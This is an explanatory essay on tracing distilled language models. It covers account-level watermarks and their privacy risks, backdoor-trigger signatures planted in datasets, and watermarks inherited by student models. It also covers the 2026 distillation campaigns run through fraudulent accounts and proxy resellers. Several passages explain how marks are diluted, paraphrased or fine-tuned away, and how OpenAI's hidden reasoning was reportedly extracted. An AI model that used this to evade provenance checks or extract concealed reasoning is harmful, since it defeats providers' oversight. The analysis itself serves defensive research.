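A mark that identifies the account would stay in the text wherever someone copied it. A person who used a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint about an employer would leave an account number in it, and readers would have no way to notice. Someone who couldn't connect the number to a name might still be able to link several anonymous posts by the same person.

The danger depends largely on who can read the mark. Anthropic already offers its detector to selected organisations, including regulators, law enforcement and the media. With the current watermark, they can learn only that Claude was probably involved. If they could also read a user-level mark, they could expose a source or a whistleblower.

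Defenders of user-level marks can reply that only published text can be traced. The mark doesn't reveal a customer's private conversations, which the provider usually has in its log anyway. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where tracing would protect people, in which a scammer runs a chatbot that persuades victims to send money and moves to another platform when one bans it. If the provider could identify the scammer's account from the messages, it could cut off access or help the police.

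The reply is reasonable for customers whose outputs the provider stores. For text that the provider never stored or has since deleted, a mark would create a link to the account that otherwise wouldn't exist. Even an unpublished private letter becomes traceable as soon as its recipient passes it to someone with access to the detector. A promise that only published text is traceable also doesn't help people who write anonymously, because they often intend to publish.

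A provider could reduce the risk by keeping Trace to itself and offering outsiders only Detect. It would have to run Detect on its own servers and return only a yes or no, because in Cohen and colleagues' scheme, anyone with the detection keys could read the bits of a codeword. They could then link texts from the same account without knowing whose it was. The provider could also limit user-level marks to high-volume API accounts, where distillation is a realistic concern, and leave them out of consumer chatbots. Businesses that build products on the API would still pass marked text to their own users, but the mark would identify the business rather than the person who typed the prompt.

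## Student models trained on marked outputs

A customer can train a student model on an owner's answers without publishing the answers. The owner may then have no leaked text to compare with its log, and may only be able to query the student model or, if the developer released the weights, inspect them.

The 2009 formula starts with a leaked set S, where each object is either in S or not, but a student model provides no such list. Each training example changes many of the model's weights slightly, and later examples change the same weights again. A watermark remains only as a slight preference for some words over others, which can be detected only in averages over thousands of predictions.

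Treating each word the student writes as a leaked object doesn't fix the formula. Suppose 1,000 accounts received text that could have taught the student a particular word choice. The guess probability is 0.999, because the student would almost certainly have made that choice without that text. Each account's chance of having supplied it is 0.001/1,000, or one in a million. Every account's guilt score reaches 0.63 after a million such words and 0.99995 after ten million.

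A more useful measure is the p-value, the probability that a student that never saw the marked text would show at least as strong a preference by chance. It is unrelated to the guess probability p. An owner that acts only on p-values of 0.001 or less will have a false-match rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per test. A p-value is not a probability of guilt. If every customer received the same mark, even a tiny p-value is evidence about the teacher but not about any particular customer.

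### A signature for each recipient

In *DataDetective* (2024), Wegerhoff, Shapira and colleagues extended the problem of identifying the guilty recipient to machine learning. They cite Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina's guilt model and point out that it examines leaked records, whereas a data set's owner may find only a model trained on the data.

In their setting, the owner of a collection of labelled images shares copies with many recipients. The owner hides a backdoor in each copy, so that a model trained on it responds to certain triggers in a prearranged way. The triggers, such as a small picture of a rubber duck, are added to some of the images. All recipients get the same triggers, but the labels on those images differ between copies. Images with the duck might be labelled "truck" in one copy and "frog" in another. A model trained on the first copy learns to classify almost any image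 containing the duck as a truck.

Each recipient's combination of triggers and labels is its signature. Five triggers, each with one of ten labels, give 10⁵, or 100,000, possible signatures. The number of triggers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients, so the owner can test a suspect model without a separate set of queries for each recipient.

To read a signature, the owner gives the model test images with and without each trigger. If the trigger changes the pattern of predicted labels, the owner takes the most common label among the images with the trigger. The owner then runs a second statistical test to check that the trigger makes the model more likely to give that label. The owner needs the probabilities the model assigns to the labels, but not its weights.

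Wegerhoff and colleagues tried this on two kinds of image classifier and three image collections, with 5, 10 or 15 triggers. On average they read between 98 and 100 per cent of the trigger-label pairs correctly. In unmarked models they wrongly found at most 6 per cent of the pairs. The marks lowered the classifiers' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. On the collection with the most labels, some models gave the planted label for fewer than half of the images with a trigger, but the owner could still read nearly all of the signature, because the test uses the most common label.

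Each trigger-label pair works like a planted object that survives training. A tenth of the recipients may share any one pair, but only one has the whole combination of pairs. This makes image classifiers a fairly easy case for the 2009 approach.

The results are less conclusive about recipients than about pairs. Wegerhoff and colleagues report that they identified the leaker every time with as little as 1 per cent of the images marked, but they don't state how many recipients they had to choose from. Their design also lets two signatures differ in only one pair, so a single misread pair could point to an innocent recipient, just as a misread bit can in a text watermark. Making signatures differ in several pairs would reduce this risk.

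Wegerhoff and colleagues planned to extend the method beyond images. The method doesn't transfer easily to an API, because its marks are wrong labels and a provider can't give paying customers wrong answers to trace them. The language-model methods of 2026 instead use marks that are meant to leave the answers useful. Most of them also go back to the simpler problem of detecting whether a student learned from a particular teacher.

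### Word choices that a student inherits

Chang and colleagues credit Tom Sander and colleagues with showing in 2024 that text watermarks can survive distillation. For example, the secret key might make a teacher model favour "grey" over "overcast" after the word "and". The teacher's text then contains "and grey" more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on that text becomes slightly more likely to write the phrase.

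The student can learn such a preference only if the same context comes up repeatedly. That happens often when the watermark depends on one preceding token but much less often when it depends on three, so longer contexts leave a weaker trace.

*TextSeal* describes a test under favourable conditions. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems, and the experimenters kept the 2,352 solutions that passed their quality checks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on these solutions, then fed the same solutions back to it and recorded which token it rated most probable at each position.

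The owner scores each of these predictions with the secret key, as it would score the tokens of a suspicious passage. An inherited bias raises the average score. Each combination of context and predicted token counts only once, because repeats aren't independent evidence. Within a solution, the owner also scores only the first occurrence of each context, since the student could otherwise get a high score by copying a word it had just read.

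After more than a million predictions, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁶. In a separate comparison, the same paper reports about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for what appears to be the same student and does not explain the difference. Both figures are far below any threshold an owner would use. For a student trained on text with Google's SynthID-Text watermark, the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The watermark did not make the solutions less useful for training. The student's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 64.5 to 79.9 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent for a student trained on unmarked solutions. But the test for the watermark required the student's weights and the exact text it had trained on, all of which was marked. An owner investigating a competitor's API may have none of these advantages.

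### A stronger mark at a higher price

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) try to leave a trace that an owner can find without the weights or the training text. They use "fingerprint" for a mark that identifies the teacher. Their method starts from the green and red word lists described earlier. The usual design gives every green token the same boost, even tokens that the model would hardly ever write and that a student would learn little from.

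The new method adjusts the boost with a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. For each token t, the adjustment is proportional to

Δₜ = qₜ · (gₜ − L)

where qₜ is the probability that the proxy assigns to the token, gₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens.

Suppose the proxy gives the green tokens "so" and "hence" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the red token "thus" 0.3, and other red tokens the remaining 0.1. L is then 0.6. The adjustment is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "so", 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for "hence" and 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18 for "thus". The method therefore makes the largest adjustments to the words that a student is likely to use. When the proxy is almost certain of the next token, the adjustment is close to zero, whether that token is green or red.

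Xu and colleagues derive the formula by asking which token would most increase the proxy's probability of choosing green tokens if the proxy trained on it. The exact calculation would be too slow to repeat for every token, so they use an approximation that treats all tokens' scores as equally easy to change and independent of each other.

To test a student, the owner gives it n partial answers with different endings and has it add one token to each. If g is the share of green tokens among its choices, and half of the vocabulary is green, then

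p-value = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 partial answers, a green share of 52 per cent gives a p-value of 0.0003, but 51 per cent gives 0.14. The owner would need many more answers to establish the smaller bias; with 100,000, its p-value falls to about 2 in a billion.

In the hardest setting, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model of about the same size as the proxy. The owner had neither the student's weights nor its training text. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked solutions to maths problems and 100 on unmarked ones. They detected 55 per cent of the marked students without flagging any unmarked student, compared with 24 per cent for the ordinary green-list watermark. Finding no false matches among 100 unmarked students is still compatible with an underlying false-match rate of up to about 3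 per cent.

The mark was strong enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy. The teacher solved 67 per cent of the problems, compared with about 80 per cent under a weaker version of the same mark. A company is unlikely to accept such a loss for every customer of its best model. Xu and colleagues expect providers to apply the mark only to streams of requests they already suspect of being used for distillation.

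### One key against 999 decoys

The watermark test by Chang and colleagues also works with text alone, and it avoids this loss of quality by using watermarks that, like Gumbel-max, don't distort the teacher's choices. The owner picks a skill that the suspect seems to have learned from the teacher, such as maths, and proceeds as follows:

1. It sends the suspect 1,900 prompts from that field and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens altogether.
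2. It runs the answers through a small, unmarked model called the probe. For each answer, it calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that answer more probable. It averages these directions over all the answers.
3. It does the same for answers that the teacher writes under the real watermark key, and under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
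4. It removes the directions that ordinary models have in common, such as those that come from solving maths problems or laying out an answer. The experiments estimated 100 such directions from 43 public models.
5. It measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches the direction for each key, and ranks the keys.

The p-value is the real key's place in the ranking divided by 1,000. If the suspect model was never trained on text marked with the real key, that key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. The false-match rate for a first place is therefore 1 in 1,000, and the owner doesn't need to know how similar unrelated models normally are.

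Chang and colleagues developed the test after comparing the weights of students trained on marked and unmarked text. Learning the task moved both sets of weights in the same general direction, but the watermark added a small shift. Moving the weights slightly back along that shift destroyed the trace, while much larger moves in the task direction left it detectable. They use the term "watermark basin" for the region where the trace survives.

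The researchers trained 1,200 student models for each of three context lengths, starting from 24 models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, the right key ranked first for 79 per cent of the students. With three preceding tokens, it ranked first for 45 per cent. An earlier test that counts favoured words in the student's answers detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent of the students, respectively, at the same false-match rate.

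Most of the worst results came from very small students that had barely learned any maths. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base reached 87 per cent on school maths problems after distillation, and with three preceding tokens its key came first only 24 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a student can escape detection only by giving up the capability that made distillation worthwhile.

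Detection also depends on the teacher. With the same 3-billion-parameter student and three preceding tokens, the test detected every student of Llama-3.1-8B but only 30 per cent of the students of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It detected 78 per cent of students when the teacher used SynthID-Text, the method on which Anthropic's watermark is based. This is encouraging for Anthropic, although its settings may differ.

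The owner also has to guess what the student learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students trained on one collection of maths problems, using prompts from that collection and from others. At a false-match rate of 1 per cent, and again with three preceding tokens, they detected 83 per cent of the students with prompts from the original collection and 38 per cent with another set of competition problems. They detected 10 per cent with school maths problems, 4 per cent with programming tasks and 1 per cent with ordinary conversation, which is no better than chance. A negative result in one field is therefore weak evidence about the others.

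### Marks in grades and behaviour

Some developers have their own model write the answers and pay for a stronger model to grade them. They then train their model to get higher grades. This training uses none of the stronger model's text, so a text watermark can't carry over to their model.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the grades used to train the student. The owner chooses several features that come in two versions, such as double or single quotation marks in a program, and secretly prefers one version of each. The grader scores answers from 0 to 100. If an answer deserves at least 60 and shows one of the two versions, the grader adds 5 points for the preferred version or subtracts 5 for the other. Over many rounds of training, the student comes to use the preferred versions more often.

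Marks can be choices of method as well as superficial features. Li and colleagues used four such choices for their largest student, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, including whether to solve a geometry problem with coordinates and whether to count possibilities directly or by adding and subtracting overlapping groups. GPT-6 Astra did the grading.

They trained four marked copies of this student and four of a smaller Llama model. They compared each copy with 100 students of the same type, half given ordinary grades and half given grades that favoured unrelated features. Each marked student followed the owner's preferences more closely than all 100 of its comparison students, which gives a p-value of 1/101. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. Marking didn't reduce accuracy on the tasks, which was up to about one percentage point higher than with ordinary grades.

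These results show that a student can inherit a mark from grades alone. There is weaker evidence that the mark follows the particular code the owner registered. Li and colleagues treated the four preferences as a code of plus and minus signs and rescored the students' answers under other codes. On average, the score fell by half when they reversed one sign and to zero when they reversed two.

But these averages follow from arithmetic. The score is the sum of four contributions, one for each preference, and its average over every way of reversing two of the four signs is always zero, whatever the student learned. A particular wrong code can still score above the detection threshold, which was no higher than 1.5 in these experiments. For example, if the contributions are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the right code scores 8, and the code with the last two signs reversed scores 4.

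Li and colleagues trained students under only one code in each setting. A better test would be to train students under several codes and check whether each student matches its own code. Four signs allow only 16 codes, or eight if any two codes must differ in at least two places, as Li and colleagues require. An owner with thousands of customers would need many more features, and the student would have to learn each one.

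Other methods from 2026 work above the level of single words. Xinhang Ma and colleagues rewrite the teacher's reasoning before customers see it. Chang and colleagues class this among defences that make distillation harder rather than detectable. In *Asking Back*, Guang Yang and colleagues put behavioural marks into the model's interactions with users, which Li and colleagues describe as a way to trace distillation from full responses. Neither description mentions different marks for different customers.

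### Diluted, rewritten and retrained

In most of these experiments, all the student's training data was marked. A developer who combines several sources trains the student on a smaller share of marked data. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of that share by keeping the training set at 1,900 solutions and varying how many had the watermark, which depended on three preceding tokens. When no more than 10 per cent of the solutions were marked, the test did no better than chance. When 75 per cent were marked, it detected more than 90 per cent of the students at a false-match rate of 1 per cent.

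Xu and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked answers from the same teacher and trained ten students on each mixture. Here too, the evidence weakened as the marked share fell, and at small shares it was weak for both their own method and the ordinary green list. They had made the mark so strong for this experiment that the teacher solved only 52 per cent of the problems.

The formula for their p-value can be used to estimate how much harder detection becomes when only part of the training data is marked. Suppose the student's preference for green words shrinks in proportion to the marked share. If fully marked training data leads to a green share of 52 per cent, data that is one-tenth marked leads to 50.2 per cent. The owner then needs 100 times as many partial answers to reach the same p-value, or a million instead of 10,000.

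It isn't clear whether the share of marked text or the amount matters more. Ten per cent of 1,900 solutions is only 190. A developer who mixes a million marked answers with nine million others would give the student the same share but thousands of times as many examples of each preference. None of the experiments described here is large enough to show whether the trace would survive at that scale.

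The results for text watermarks come from students trained on the teacher's own wording, so they don't cover rewritten outputs. Strong paraphrasing removes most of a watermark from the text, as the tests on API text showed, and a student can't learn word choices that are no longer there. A developer may also replace the wording for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Chang and colleagues cite work that used a teacher's short answers and summaries to generate long reasoning examples, which gave much of the benefit of the original reasoning. Another model has written most of the words in such a training set. Marks in the choice of method might survive rewording better, but that would need its own test.

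Developers also commonly continue training a student after distillation, and the effect on detection depends on the kind of training. When Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, their test still flagged every student at a false-match rate of 5 per cent. Further fine-tuning on new examples made detection much less reliable. With a watermark that depended on one preceding token, the test had detected all the students at a false-match rate of 1 per cent. It detected 1 per cent of students after fine-tuning on general reasoning examples and 16 per cent after fine-tuning on multilingual maths.

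The further training improved the students' maths accuracy by about five and seven percentage points, so a developer could remove the trace just by improving the model. A test that used the weights and the original training text still detected 82 per cent of the students after the general training and 97 per cent after the multilingual training.

The marks in grades lasted longer. A preference about how to end a maths solution raised the smaller Llama model's use of the favoured ending by 43.6 percentage points on one test set. After 1,024 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the increase was still 39.2 points. In the larger model, the effect of preferences about methods fell only from 15.4 to 15.2 points. Li and colleagues suggest that general training overwrites solution methods less easily than habits of style. Training designed to remove the mark weakened it far more.

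### From the teacher to the account

To test whether a mark can identify an account, researchers have to train student models on text with different marks and check that each student matches the mark in its training text. The table shows which experiments did this.

| Experiment | Did students receive different marks? | What a match can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Wegerhoff and colleagues | Yes, in image data, with an unstated number of recipients | The recipient of the data |
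| *TextSeal* | No | The teacher |
| Xu and colleagues | No | The teacher |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes, up to 100 keys in a setting, with one key for each student | The key |
| Li and colleagues | No, one code in each setting | The grader |

Chang and colleagues come closest to an account-level test for language models, although they present their work as a way to prove distillation from a teacher. If an owner gave every account its own key, the 999 decoys could stand for other customers. The test would then have picked the right customer out of 1,000 for 79 per cent of the students with one preceding token and 45 per cent with three.

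As with fingerprinted weights, an owner that accused whichever account matched best would always accuse somebody. The owner would need decoys to show that the top match is better than chance, and more of them as the number of accounts grows. For a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 per account, it would need at least 99,999 decoys. The experiments used 512 teacher answers for each key, so that many decoys would take about 51 million answers.

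A more basic difficulty is that an operator may pool outputs from several accounts, while every student in these experiments learned from text marked with a single key. If an operator collects equal amounts through 30 accounts with separate keys, each key marks only about 3 per cent of the training set, a share that was too small to detect in the dilution experiment. The other 97 per cent would carry the other accounts' marks instead of none, and the effect of such a mixture on a student is unknown.

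Watermarks that encode an account number have the same problem within a single account. In the scheme by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, each block of text carries one bit of the user's codeword. With 20 bits, the key for any one position marks only about 5 per cent of the text. An owner can read the bits from the marked text by examining each block separately, but a student model blends the blocks together, so the owner would have to detect 20 diluted marks.

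Providers could avoid some of this dilution by marking selectively, as Xu and colleagues suggest for other reasons. If a provider already suspects account 417, it can give that account its own key. If it suspects that 30 accounts belong to one operator, it can give all 30 the same key. It then has only one key to compare with decoys, which is the test Chang and colleagues ran. A match would point to the group rather than to a single account in it. The method also requires the provider to identify the group before the operator collects the text.

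Xu and colleagues found a much stronger trace when they tested a student with the exact text it had trained on than with new answers to the same prompts. An owner with complete logs could therefore run the test on each account's logged answers and look for the account with the strongest result, even if all accounts shared one key. None of these experiments compared accounts in this way. Xu and colleagues also note that, without a watermark, most methods for telling whether a language model trained on a particular text during its initial training do little better than chance.

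### Resemblance without a mark

An owner that did not mark its model's outputs can still look for the teacher's writing patterns in the student's answers. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace each word in an answer with its part of speech, so that "the old model failed" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. They then count sequences of three to five labels.

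The method builds a profile of the sequences each candidate teacher tends to use. It drops the 15 per cent of sequences that differ least between the candidates, then measures how close the student's answers are to each profile. It also corrects for candidates whose writing resembles that of all the others. If no candidate stands out clearly enough, the method can return no match.

Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 from pools of ten candidates for all twelve, with each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly found that the two models the students had started from did not match DeepSeek-R1.

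In a controlled test, the researchers trained 19 small students on maths and 19 on conversation. The method, which needs only text, identified the teacher of 18 in the first group and 15 in the second. When they removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, it never identified one of the others as the teacher. However, accuracy fell sharply when the list included closely related models, and further fine-tuning could make the original teacher impossible to identify. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a failure to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it.

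Even perfect accuracy in identifying the teacher model would not identify the account that supplied its outputs. If accounts 417 and 418 both received thousands of ordinary answers from the same model, those answers would share the model's grammatical patterns, and a student trained on either set would acquire the same resemblance. Because the resemblance is equally probable under either account, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A closer match to the teacher raises the probability that the student was trained on the teacher's text, but does not change the odds between the accounts.

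The student could also have picked up these habits from published model outputs, without either account's involvement. A student can learn from more than one teacher model. Jang and colleagues found traces of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dream-7B, whose published training data includes answers from both.

Accounts differ in what they ask about. If a student resembles the teacher only in organic chemistry, the owner has some reason to look at accounts that sent many chemistry prompts. Chang and colleagues found a strong trace in the field the student models had trained on and almost none in others, which suggests that such differences can be visible from outside. They would narrow the search, but customers who sent similar chemistry prompts would remain equally suspect.

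## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

American AI companies reported several large distillation campaigns in 2026. Investigators mostly started from accounts with unusual traffic rather than from a student model, worked out which of those accounts belonged together, and then looked for the operator. The guilty-agent method instead starts from leaked material and traces it to a recipient.

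A provider that starts from the accounts knows what text each one received, but still has to find out who collected the text and whether they trained a model on it.

### Anthropic's evidence against three companies

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese language-model developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have opened accounts there in their own names.

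Repeated prompts revealed the accounts. One request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Such patterns are good evidence that the accounts are connected and that somebody wants training data, but they don't identify that person or company.

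Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic was still watching the MiniMax campaign when it released a new Claude model, and nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

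A clue is stronger evidence the less likely it would be if the named company had no connection to the accounts. Without such a connection, metadata that leads to particular researchers would be a very unlikely coincidence. An impostor could fake a match with a public profile, but it is hard to see why they would keep that up for 3.4 million exchanges. The timing is weaker evidence because many developers were working on coding models then, and any heavy user of Claude might switch to a better version on the day it came out.

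Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions. It described its evidence but published no addresses, metadata or payment records, so outsiders can't check the matches. It may have good reason to withhold these records, since an operator who learns which details exposed the accounts can remove those details next time.

OpenAI also connected accounts to people, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In June, Anthropic made a further accusation, against the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Uren (2026) dates that campaign from 22 April to 5 June and quotes Anthropic's description of it as the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic reported 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according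 to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

### The US government's accusations

The White House also raised the issue in an April memo. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the memo's author, science adviser Michael Kratsios, as saying that foreign groups were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models. In July, the administration accused Moonshot of building its flagship model, Kimi K3, with technology taken from Anthropic.

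In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the most detailed government document, a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the US agency for the security of civilian networks. The three agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

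The agencies list the American models that each company distilled and the skills it sought. Moonshot, for example, supposedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and the earlier Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. But in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies don't explain how they reached these conclusions.

That gap matters most for the claims about training. A provider's log can show which answers an account received, but not what happened to them afterward. To know that the answers were used to train Kimi K3 and not for some other project, the agencies would need a source inside Moonshot, intercepted messages or a test of K3 itself. An intelligence agency may well have a source or intercepted messages and be unable to say so.

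The agencies say DeepSeek collected outputs for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it distilled in that period includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have been careless with the end date or had later versions of the DeepSeek models in mind. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without a traceable account.

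### OpenAI's core cluster

On 30 September, OpenAI made a narrower claim in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that, starting in the first week of July, users had been getting its models to reveal reasoning that the company hides from customers. Johnson (2026) reports in the CyberScoop article *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

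OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. This caution is sensible because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group could find it. If the method had spread between groups, or a reseller had offered it to customers, thousands of accounts could have sent similar prompts for different operators.

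Johnson's report gives no figure for the size of the core cluster. Moonshot would be behind most of the campaign if the cluster had 10,000 of the 15,000 users, but if it had only 200, most of the users would still be unexplained.

Johnson also points out that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". Anthropic said what kinds of evidence it had, so readers can judge whether such evidence would be convincing if it were accurate, but they can judge OpenAI's attribution only by the company's general reliability.

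### Marks and the behaviour of the student

Anthropic's February evidence all comes from its traffic records, public information about the companies, and business partners. Anthropic mentions no watermark and no test of a student model. It could not have tested MiniMax's model at first, because it found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. An investigation that starts from the accounts can therefore be finished before a student model is available to test.

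The agencies' passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot don't mention marks or tests either, and OpenAI published no technical evidence. The July statement on Kimi K3 is the most interesting case because it was about a finished model. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers interviewed about the claim pointed to the lack of evidence for it. The White House had not published results from any watermark test or comparison of K3's answers with Claude's.

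Such a test would be better suited to this accusation than to identifying an account. The White House was claiming that one named company's model had learned from Claude, so using the same watermark for all of Claude's customers would be enough to test the claim. Johnson describes Kimi as open-source, which suggests that Anthropic could also run the more sensitive tests that need the student model's weights. This assumes that Claude's text carried a watermark when Moonshot allegedly collected it, and that Moonshot didn't rewrite the text before training.

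Even after a positive result, Moonshot could argue that it bought a collection of Claude's answers from a data supplier, or gathered them from public websites, without controlling any of the fraudulent accounts. The test would be evidence only about what K3 learned. To show that Moonshot also collected the text through those accounts, an accuser would need the account records.

### Resellers, aggregators and shared subscriptions

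The agencies describe a grey market of proxy services called "transfer stations". A station holds accounts with American providers and sells access to people who can't or don't want to open their own. The customer sends a prompt to the station, which forwards it through one of its accounts and returns the answer. The provider sees the station's account and payment details, and usually its network address.

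Large stations spread their traffic over many accounts on the provider's own API and on cloud platforms that offer its models. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. Just Security says the replacements appeared within hours. The agencies say some distillers automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one.

An aggregator, which may be an ordinary business, offers models from many companies through a single connection, so its customers don't have to sign up with each provider. According to the agencies, third-party aggregators automatically obscure information about the user, and Chinese companies take advantage of this. If so, aggregators remove the kind of metadata that led Anthropic to DeepSeek's researchers. A less thorough reseller may still pass on those details, so the strength of an attribution can depend on which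 route the operator chose.

The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and let teams of developers share them, which costs less than paying for each request. Because several people use one account, its records may be enough to identify their employer but not the person who typed a given prompt.

Suppose a man in Singapore sells his verified account to a transfer station. A data company in another country rents access from the station, collects 50,000 answers about programming and sells them to an AI developer. Four parties now have some connection with the account:

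| Party | What it did | What the provider's records show |
|---|---|---|
| The man in Singapore | Registered the account | His name and identity documents |
| The transfer station | Controlled the account and paid for it | A payment method and a network address |
| The data company | Wrote the prompts | The text of the prompts, perhaps some metadata |
| The AI developer | Trained a model on the answers | Nothing |

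The registered holder is the easiest of the four to find and the least likely to know about the training. The developer may have acted in good faith if the data company lied about where the answers came from. A station could also save everything that passes through it and sell copies later, in which case even the customer who wrote the prompts would be innocent.

The 2009 method assumes that the owner knows who its recipients are. In the reported campaigns, one operator may control thousands of accounts, and a reseller's account may serve many unrelated customers. An owner can fix the first problem by treating a group of accounts as a single recipient, as long as it has found the whole group. It can't do much about the second without the reseller's records, and a reseller that exists to hide its customers is unlikely to share those records.

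### How little each account received

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 per account. That average hides large differences. Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic called "hundreds" of accounts, so each of them must have received several thousand. The table assumes that there were 500:

| Group of accounts | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
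|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 |
| Moonshot, if it used 500 accounts | 3.4 million | 500 | 6,800 |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax, on the same assumption | 13.15 million | 23,500 | 560 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 |
| OpenAI's suspicious users on 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

Few of these averages would stand out on their own. The accounts allegedly linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 requests a day each over 45 days, and a programmer with a coding assistant can send more. A limit on requests per account would therefore miss most of the accounts or block many honest customers. The provider has to compare accounts with each other, which is how Anthropic says it found them.

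Small shares are an even bigger problem for an owner who starts from the student model. If MiniMax trained a model on 13 million exchanges, an account with 667 of them supplied about 0.005 per cent of the data. Each of Moonshot's 500 accounts would have supplied, on average, 0.2 per cent of that company's collection. The tests on student models did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training data carried the mark. The average Moonshot account's share is 50 times smaller than a tenth, and any data the developer added from other sources would reduce it further.

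The same 667 exchanges would be more than enough to identify an account if the owner found the text itself. The Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for two of the three companies, with most going to MiniMax. On that assumption, an average account received between 7 and 17 million tokens. The scheme by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach needs only about 34,000 tokens to encode a 20-bit account number if nobody edits the text. The owner could therefore probably trace a recovered data set to nearly every account involved, but probably could not trace the student model alone to any of them.

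OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret because four requests per user over two days is an average, and it counts only prompts that fitted the suspicious pattern. Some users may have sent one such prompt and others hundreds. A user who sent one or two might just have been curious or trying something they had read about online. The case against such a user depends almost entirely on their connection to the other accounts, and a similar prompt is much weaker evidence of a connection than a shared payment card.

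It is also uncertain how much a company gains from this text. Interconnects compares its estimate with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and concludes that ten times as much could meaningfully improve a developer's training. But it adds that another model's answers are difficult to use in practice, and that researchers have often seen such answers make the model trained on them worse. The agencies' view is much stronger: they call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' work. The number of exchanges can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much a company's model learned from the text it collected.

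### Replies and doubts

None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot also didn't answer CyberScoop's questions about Kimi K3 before publication in July. Silence is weak evidence either way, since lawyers often advise companies to say nothing whether or not an accusation is true.

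After the claim about Kimi K3, the Chinese government insisted that China's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On 9 September the Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory. It argued that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

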